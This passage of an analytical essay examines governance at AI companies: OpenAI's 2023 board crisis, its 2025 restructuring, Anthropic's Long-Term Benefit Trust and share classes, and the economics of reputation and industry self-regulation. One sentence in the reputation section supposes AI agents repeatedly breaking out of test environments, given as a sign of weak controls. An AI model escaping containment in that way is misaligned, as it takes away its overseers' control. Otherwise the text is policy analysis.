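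Toner told the court in 2026 that there was no single cause for Altman's firing. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. In 2024 she had said that Altman didn't tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release and gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. At the trial, Altman denied that he was dishonest.

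Sutskever's memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Some of the evidence was secondhand. Sutskever later testified that the memo's account of what Altman had told Murati about a colleague's opinion on OpenAI's safety review of new models came from Murati, and that he had not asked the colleague. Dario Amodei also kept critical notes on Altman while working at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

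These accounts are mostly consistent. The directors don't seem to have acted because of any one dangerous model. But part-time directors learn about a company's safety mainly from its chief executive, so if they can't believe him, they can't tell whether the company is being careful. WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety matters less for a board whose main job is to oversee safety.

The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves. They had planned the dismissal in secret because, as Sutskever put it, Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. Their statement gave no examples, and they had not prepared staff or Microsoft for the news. WilmerHale found that they hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. Sutskever had thought employees wouldn't feel strongly either way.

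### What the board could not control

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, and nobody overturned the dismissal in court or outvoted them. But they couldn't make anyone work for Shear, and if every signatory had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with 23 employees. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for its computers and much of its money. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that week that Microsoft had the rights and the capability to continue the work even if OpenAI disappeared.

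During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her view makes sense if closing a reckless company stops dangerous work, but the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, which no charity controls. If the directors had held firm, they would have lost what control they had and probably made nobody safer.

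Microsoft's offer also made the staff's threat believable. Employees who resign in protest usually give up a salary and have to find another job. Nearly everyone at OpenAI could leave together and keep working under the same boss, while those who stayed risked their shares becoming worthless. Money was probably not the only motive. Many employees admired Altman, and the board had given them little reason to accept its decision. In their letter, the staff complained that the directors had "undermined our mission and company". Toner has said that many people feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. We can't tell from the number of signatures how much each motive mattered, but the episode shows that employee pressure can defeat a board that is trying to restrain a company.

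The board's weakness also showed in how OpenAI allocated its computing power. In July 2023 the company promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another researcher, led the team, which was meant to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the team's share would fall to 2% if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold.

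The team seems to have received much less computing power than OpenAI had promised. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the 20%. Leike said when he resigned that month that his team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The charity controlled OpenAI throughout, but managers decided who got computing power. OpenAI published no figures on how it was allocated, so outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping its promise.

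### The conversion of 2025

The dismissal also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors had seen four directors nearly wipe out their stakes in a weekend. When they put in $6.6 billion in October 2024, they reserved the right to ask for it back if OpenAI didn't convert to a more conventional company within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led a $40 billion round in March 2025 that would shrink to $20 billion if the conversion wasn't finished by the end of the year. In all, $26.6 billion depended on the conversion. When OpenAI changed its plan that May, Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* asked whether the company now owed investors that sum.

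OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have given the charity a large block of shares and ended its control. Obsolete reported that more than 30 people, including former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter against it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

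OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation with no limit on what investors can earn. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held 27%. Later share issues diluted the foundation's stake to 22.5%, worth about $192 billion at the company's 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

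Whether this was a good price for removing the caps depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose everyone else's caps added up to $1 trillion. If the company were worth $852 billion, the charity would have got nothing under the old rules, so its shares are clearly better. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, while a 22.5% stake would be worth $2.25 trillion. The two arrangements pay the same at about $1.3 trillion, leaving aside the right to extra shares. The charity gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely valuable, which is the case the caps were meant for, in return for a large sum in more ordinary cases.

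### The attorneys general's conditions

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the terms the state obtained. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance the two.

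The mission-only rule is demanding. The $2 billion measure in the earlier example is worth only $0.85 billion to a selfish company with OpenAI's valuation, and the company's directors would need an α of about 6% to buy it. Under the mission-only rule, the shareholders' loss would not be a reason to refuse.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff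 must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter.

Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the letter, called the mission-only rule "a critical foundational requirement". But the rule leaves directors considerable discretion. They have to decide what counts as a safety question, and they can argue that the mission needs money and that a delay would make the world less safe by letting a less careful rival get ahead. A director who believes these arguments can sincerely follow the rule and still approve most releases.

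The foundation's independence is limited too. The agreements require only two of its directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and allowed a year to arrange this. The other directors may sit on both boards and so oversee themselves. The foundation's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no automatic veto.

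Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This overlooks the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, but his reinstatement days later supports Weissman's broader point.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

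Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business for private gain. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that he also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over up to $150 billion to the charity. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

Musk was an awkward defender of the charity because he owned a competing AI company, and witnesses testified that he had once sought control of OpenAI himself. Altman said that when Musk was asked who would control the organization after his death, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children.

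On May 18 the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) explained that the jury found Musk had known of the restructuring plans by 2021 and had three years to bring a claim. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. It left the two attorneys general as the main outside enforcers of that purpose, and they had already agreed to the new structure.

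The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported the company's first formal step, a confidential filing with regulators in June 2026. OpenAI was still privately held that autumn, when Anthropic listed. Public shareholders will not be able to elect OpenAI's directors unless the foundation agrees to change the rules. But they could sell their shares, and a falling price would reduce the wealth of the employees the board needs to keep.

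### Was the mission traded for capital?

OpenAI argues in its defense that its mission would achieve nothing without capital. A charity funded by $130 million in donations could not have trained frontier models, and its safety committee would have had no important releases to halt. Anthropic's founders reasoned the same way. Altman also argued at the trial that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity". On paper, the foundation's stake is worth more than the endowment of any other American foundation.

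The size of the stake is a poor measure of safety, though. The mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and the stake, like the Anthropic founders' pledge, could pay for only a tiny part of the loss from a catastrophe. Capital also changed who could punish the board for being careful. In 2018 an angry donor could stop giving, as Musk did, but by 2023 Microsoft, an investor, could hire almost the whole staff.

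The need for money explains only part of what OpenAI tried to give up. Its first conversion plan would have ended the charity's control, supposedly to satisfy investors. After the attorneys general insisted that the charity keep control, SoftBank still paid its full $40 billion by the end of 2025. Investors wanted the caps on their returns removed but apparently accepted the charity's control, perhaps because they expected it to interfere very little.

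Another dismissal like Altman's is unlikely. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, observed that the current directors are pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors. The safety committee's narrower power to hold back a model may be easier to use. Few employees would resign over a one-month delay to one model, and investors would lose far less than they stood to lose in 2023. But if the committee held back a major model for a year while rivals released theirs, it would need the same staff, investors and suppliers to accept the delay, and it could not force them to stay.

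## The trust, founder votes and public listing at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders also wanted people with no money at stake to choose the company's directors. Where OpenAI uses a charity for this, Anthropic uses the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who hold a single special share. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders in effect elect the other three. Investors who bought shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026 have almost no say.

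### Trustees without a financial stake

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. It is a purpose trust, which serves a goal instead of named beneficiaries, and its goal is the company's stated public purpose. Trustees without shares lose no money when a safety measure costs the company billions, so even a low α could lead them to favor the measure.

Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic must also notify them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice gives the trust's directors time to object.

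Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must tell the board's nominating committee before appointing a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained that Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. A founder therefore learns about new trustees in advance, but this notice does not give her a veto.

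In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, unlike Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Experience running institutions may be enough for choosing good directors, but it helps less in judging whether those directors are right about a dangerous model.

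### A slow start

Anthropic gave the trust its power in stages. At first the trust could choose one director out of five, and by late 2024 it was entitled to choose three. It appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. At the end of 2025 these two were still its only outside appointees. The trust had lost two of its five original trustees by April 2024 and did not name a successor until June 2025.

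The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board that month. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on April 14, giving the trust's appointees a majority for the first time. The majority lasted little more than five weeks, until Kreps resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by early October, when loops described the board. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

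There is no sign that the board ever split this way, and finding a good director takes time. But the trust was meant to provide an independent majority, and for most of its first three years it did not. It may also be unable to restore that majority alone, since Zinner notes that one of its four seats requires an additional approval. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three of the board's seven seats without help.

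### Five classes of shares

Anthropic set out five classes of shares in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026. Two carry a claim on the company's profits, and the other three exist to assign votes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
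| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose and decides most other shareholder questions. In September Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to give the founders control of this vote, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Each founder owns about 240 million class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, which is about 1.3% of the company at its listing value. Together the seven own about 9%, so the other shareholders could easily outvote them if they had no class F shares. The class F shares keep the founders at 50.1% of the general vote however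 many new shares Anthropic issues, and even if they give away most of their own.

The founders decide by majority how to cast the class F vote. If they can't agree, it follows the split among class A shares, so the other shareholders decide. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, so this rule will matter more as founders leave. Class F lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, two of three remaining founders could control more than half of the general vote.

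When class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to KSL. Only one group will be up for election each year, which slows down anyone who wants to replace the board. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust could eventually become the most powerful body in the company.

This structure makes a hostile takeover practically impossible. A bidder who bought every class A share would hold only 49.9% of the general vote and would still face a board majority chosen by the trust. The structure thus prevents the "amoral drift" that Hart and Zingales warned about. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, couldn't take over either because both hold class N shares.

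### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics replied that this might make the trust worthless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the supermajority had to be or whether a few big investors could form it. An earlier version of the charter also required three-quarters of the board to approve such a change, so two of five directors could have blocked it.

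loops found nothing in the charter of September 2026 that let shareholders override the trust. Converting its share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. loops therefore concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as an exhibit to its prospectus a few weeks later.

The listing removed the danger the critics had in mind, because outside investors now hold less than half of the general vote and can't form a majority without the founders. But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

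Employees have a part in this through their class E shares. Anthropic says on the prospectus's cover that these shares vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, those matters very probably include the trust's powers. The trust mainly decides who sits on the board, so overruling it would presumably mean changing its powers or removing directors it chose. Employees lose their class E shares if they join a competitor, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, so a rival can't gain these votes by hiring them.

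Founders who wanted to get rid of the trust for their own benefit would need employees' support, which is a real safeguard. It would protect the trust much less in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees might then be able to get rid of the trust by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did.

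### A dispute over a delayed model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a profitable model. The trust's directors want six more months of testing, but the founders and the three directors they elected want to release it now. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, losing a fifth of its revenue during the delay would cost the company $6.7 billion. If the testing cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, as in the earlier example, society would gain $20 billion. But a company worth $1.5 trillion would need an α of about 28% to accept the delay, so even people who care a good deal about safety could disagree.

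The board would decide whether to release the model. If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors all oppose the release, they win by four votes to three. The founders can't dismiss these directors, because that power belongs to the trust, and their 50.1% of the general vote doesn't help because shareholders don't vote on release dates. If one of the trust's four seats is empty, the vote is three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei would then break the tie and Anthropic would release the model.

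The founders also win if they persuade just one of the trust's directors. This could easily happen, since these directors would rely on managers for information, as OpenAI's did. The trustees could replace a director who changed sides, but they would need to be confident that the director was wrong.

If the founders lose the vote, they can ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust. They can also threaten to leave, and the directors would have to consider who would run the company without them. In either case, the outcome depends on the employees. Those who agree with the trust's directors can keep the delay in place by refusing to back the founders, but those who think the directors have misunderstood the risk, or who fear for the value of their shares, can probably end it.

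The founders could also be the ones who want to wait, and the directors the ones who want to sell. The trust's three appointees on the board in October came from business and government, while several founders have worked on AI safety for a decade or more. In such a dispute, the power to overrule the trust would favor caution. Whether the structure makes Anthropic safer depends on the aims of the people it puts in control.

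### What the public-benefit duty adds

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may help other people only as far as this also serves shareholders. The founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had tried to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from ever changing the site's culture of giving most of its services away. In 2010, a Delaware judge struck down their main defense and held that directors of a for-profit corporation can't adopt a policy of not maximizing its value for shareholders.

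Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to balance profit with other interests. This gives them more freedom than the directors of an ordinary corporation. They can delay a model for humanity's sake without claiming that the delay will be profitable, and they can reject a high bid from a buyer who would abandon the company's mission.

But the duty requires very little caution. A court will accept a decision by directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Reasonable people disagree about how dangerous AI is, so directors could probably defend either a long delay or a quick release. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions is stricter on paper.

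Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the shares, which would have meant about $30 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,100 shares at that price, and shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it. The listing therefore greatly increased the number of people who could sue. However, most of them bought shares to make money, and they could just as well sue directors for giving too little weight to profit.

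The people the duty is meant to protect can't enforce it. Under Delaware law, the company's public purpose doesn't give its directors a duty to those people. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue for damages, but that is ordinary liability, with the limits Shavell described. The trust agreement, as its designers explained it in 2023, allowed the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders to enforce the trust, but not the public. Anthropic has no outside enforcer of its mission comparable to the two attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's foundation.

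The company could also give up its public-benefit status. Delaware's default rule requires only the board's approval and a majority of the shareholder vote. The founders hold that majority, but if all seven board seats were full, they would still need the vote of at least one of the trust's directors.

### The listing

Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that the company's public-benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Demand was strong, however. On November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later it increased the offering to 980 million shares and set the price at $83, which gave the company its $1.5 trillion valuation.

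Trading began on November 19. When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering had raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares the banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of class N shares at the same price. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock.

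Anthropic warned investors, in a passage quoted by Lichtenberg, that holders of class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. It also described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and disclosed the directors' balancing duty. Investors who bought shares after these warnings will find it hard to claim later that a costly delay surprised them.

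Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. Investors may therefore have paid $83 because they expected few such sacrifices. The high price shows that they would accept weak voting rights, which are common in technology companies. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cited. We won't know how patient Anthropic's investors are until the company gives up a large profit.

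### Other companies with protected missions

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had a mission but no special votes to protect it. It was certified as a socially responsible business when it went public in 2015. Its share price soon fell well below its first-day level, and in 2017 an activist investor called for lower costs. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff that year. It also let its certification lapse, because keeping it would have required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation. Etsy's shares later rose sharply, so its shareholders had little reason to regret the change. Anthropic's investors can't replace its board in this way.

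Ben & Jerry's had more protection. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in response, according to Fortune (2026). Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told the magazine that the independent directors could do what they wanted regardless of the damage to Unilever, and that the company couldn't easily remove them.

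But Unilever had kept control of Ben & Jerry's finances and operations. In 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued to sell the ice cream. The independent board sued but failed to stop the sale. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it elects the directors of the whole company, who have authority over its money and contracts.

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk is closer to Anthropic in size and structure. A foundation owns a little over a quarter of its shares but holds about three-quarters of the votes, so no bidder can buy the company without the foundation's consent. Many other large Danish companies have similar owners. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. Lower debt and more stable management should help a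 company plan beyond the next quarter.

Independent owners can still respond to a falling share price. Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value in the year to mid-2025 as Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss drugs, and the company replaced its chief executive. That autumn, the chairman of the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk demanded faster change. Seven directors left, including the board's chairman, whom he replaced. The foundation had blocked outside investors from taking control, but it used its votes to demand much of what they would have wanted.

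Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that Danish companies performed better financially when their foundation kept more distance from management. Anthropic's separate trustees are closer to that arrangement than OpenAI's overlapping boards are. But neither study measured whether an independent owner makes a company give up profit to protect outsiders from a disaster, and a drug company can survive for a century without doing so.

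### Pressures that don't need votes

Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its founders or sell control to a bidder, but they can sell their shares. A 10% fall from the offer price would reduce the company's value by $150 billion, make new capital more expensive and make the shares Anthropic gives its staff less attractive. Employees can also see every day how much a decision has changed their wealth.

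The money from the listing should make Anthropic less sensitive to its share price for a while. The $117 billion it kept is more than 17 times the cost of the six-month delay in the example. It would also cover the $70.7 billion the company must pay under its contracts in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, according to Zinner.

Anthropic's longer-term obligations are much larger. Its contracts come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has already ordered. It made these commitments before anyone could know whether the models it will train with that computing power will be safe to release.

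Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders and shareholders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for chips, according to Rijo. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a breach of the agreement carry 13%. If Anthropic used the whole amount at the lower rate, it would owe almost $4 billion in interest after one year. Google can make part of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. Anthropic could therefore lose financing as well as sales if a delay left it short of a target.

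Zinner points out that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to press Anthropic to release a model. Suppliers may never need to, because the directors know what the company owes. The trust's directors could outvote the founders and order a delay, but Anthropic would still have to pay for its computers.

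## When reputation makes a company careful and when it does not

Trustees can order Anthropic to delay a model, but they can't stop its customers from switching to a rival in the meantime. Customers could also make caution profitable, if a company's reputation is worth more than what it would save by being less careful.

### How trust pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. They assumed that managers put no value on honesty and that a cheated customer warns every other customer. Even then, a seller whose price only covers its costs will cheat, because it earns nothing on future sales and loses nothing when customers leave. Customers therefore have to pay more than it costs to produce good quality. The seller stays honest as long as the extra profit it expects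 in later years is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how much customers must pay above the cost of production to keep a seller from cutting quality. Suppose a seller makes one product a year. A good one costs $100 to make, but the seller could save $40 once by passing off a bad one that costs $60. If the seller's discount rate (the yearly rate at which it marks down future money) is 10%, an extra $4 a year forever is worth $40 today. The good product must therefore sell for at least $104.

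Customers don't always notice bad quality. Shapiro showed in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), that poor detection has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If customers notice the bad product only half the time, the price premium has to double to $8.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that is thinking of skipping a safety measure. Let g be the money it would save, π its yearly reputation premium, r its discount rate and d the chance that outsiders find out. If discovery ends the premium for good, the company loses future profits worth π/r. Reputation deters the shortcut when

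d × π / r > g

Suppose the premium is $3 billion a year and the discount rate is 15%. The company's reputation is then worth $20 billion. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the shortcut, the company expects to lose $2 billion by taking it, so reputation deters only shortcuts that save less than $2 billion.

In the earlier example, the $2 billion measure was worth only $1.5 billion to the selfish $1.5 trillion company, so the company didn't buy it. If the company also had a reputation worth $20 billion, it would buy the measure if the chance of discovery were above 2.5%. If the measure cost $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 42.5%. Both figures assume that customers never forgive, so discovery would cost the company the full value of its reputation. If it cost the company only half that value, the chances would have to be twice as high.

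### Why catastrophes are different

People can judge a hamburger by eating it, but using a chatbot doesn't show them whether the company that made it is risking a catastrophe. Suppose a careful company has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The careful company has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the careless one about 90%. Customers therefore learn very little from ten years without a disaster, even though one company is ten times as dangerous as the other.

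A disaster would reveal the difference, but too late to punish a company that doesn't survive it.

Customers also have little reason to pay for this kind of safety. In Shapiro's model, they pay for quality they enjoy themselves. But a business that chooses a safer, more expensive AI model pays the whole difference, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit of a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. Most customers would therefore pay too little for safety even if they knew exactly how dangerous each company was. Because customers face this externality too, their own α also matters.

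A company's leaders may also see little point in protecting its reputation beyond the next two years if they think the AI race will be over by then. The table shows how this and other changes affect the example.

| Change to the example | Value of the reputation | Chance of discovery | Reputation deters shortcuts that save less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | 10% | $2 billion |
| The shortcut is harder to detect | $20 billion | 2% | $0.4 billion |
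| The premium will last only two years | $4.9 billion | 10% | $0.49 billion |
| Each year, a 5% chance that a rival's accident ends the premium | $14 billion | 10% | $1.4 billion |
| Outside auditors check for shortcuts | $20 billion | 50% | $10 billion |

Small accidents and near-misses are the main exception, because they give customers evidence about a company's care while customers can still act on it. If a company's AI agents keep breaking out of their test environments, for example, its controls are probably weak. But a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. If customers punish every company that reports an incident, companies will look for and report fewer of them. Customers who want safety should therefore punish a company more for hiding an incident than for having one.

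### A reputation that companies share

Klein and Leffler noted that if customers can't tell which company made a bad product, every company in the industry loses sales. Something similar happened to chemical companies. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

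When companies share a reputation, each has less incentive to be careful. A company that prevents an accident also protects its rivals' reputations, but they don't pay it for this, and an accident at a rival's plant can still damage its own. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) described this as a free-rider problem, in which each company would like the others to do the work.

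American chemical companies tried to solve this problem together. In 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a program every member had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the program's first decade the association didn't expel anyone for falling short.

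King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the program reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the US government. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Well-known companies were more likely to join, and so were companies that polluted more than their peers.

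Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after the start. Their results therefore give no sign that the program improved members' performance, though they don't prove that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully have cited its own progress even if the program had no effect.

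Dirtier companies may have joined because they found it harder to cut pollution, which would make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this. To help predict whether a company would join, they used conditions at its other plants, which shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they too found that membership did not reduce pollution. In several versions of their analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to that of similar non-members.

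King and Lenox suggested that membership hid the difference between careful and careless companies, so the careless ones could benefit from the program's good name without doing the work. The association could also protect its members by improving public opinion of chemical companies, whether or not the companies polluted less. The program had no outside certification until 2002.

### Why the nuclear industry did better

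In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's nuclear plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Around 2010, INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, some of them on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing for the inspection and writing it up.

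The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of the 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. The public never saw the grades, so they affected a utility's reputation among its rivals, who understood the work far better than customers did.

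Bad grades also cost money, because the utilities' insurer could see them and charged less to insure the best plants. A utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, adds that American law required each utility to help pay for an accident at any other's plant.

The government could also step in. Starting in late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, eventually shut the plant down. An INPO panel then condemned the utility's plan to reopen it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

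American nuclear plants became safer in the three decades after Three Mile Island. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the oil spill commission reported a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s and gave INPO some of the credit. But every utility joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of federal regulation. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

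Still, the difference between the two programs makes sense, because INPO had expert inspectors, an insurer that charged for poor safety and a regulator that could close a plant, while Responsible Care mostly relied on embarrassment. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". They also noted that INPO had fewer companies to organize and that regulation had reduced competition between them. Safety could also save utilities money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

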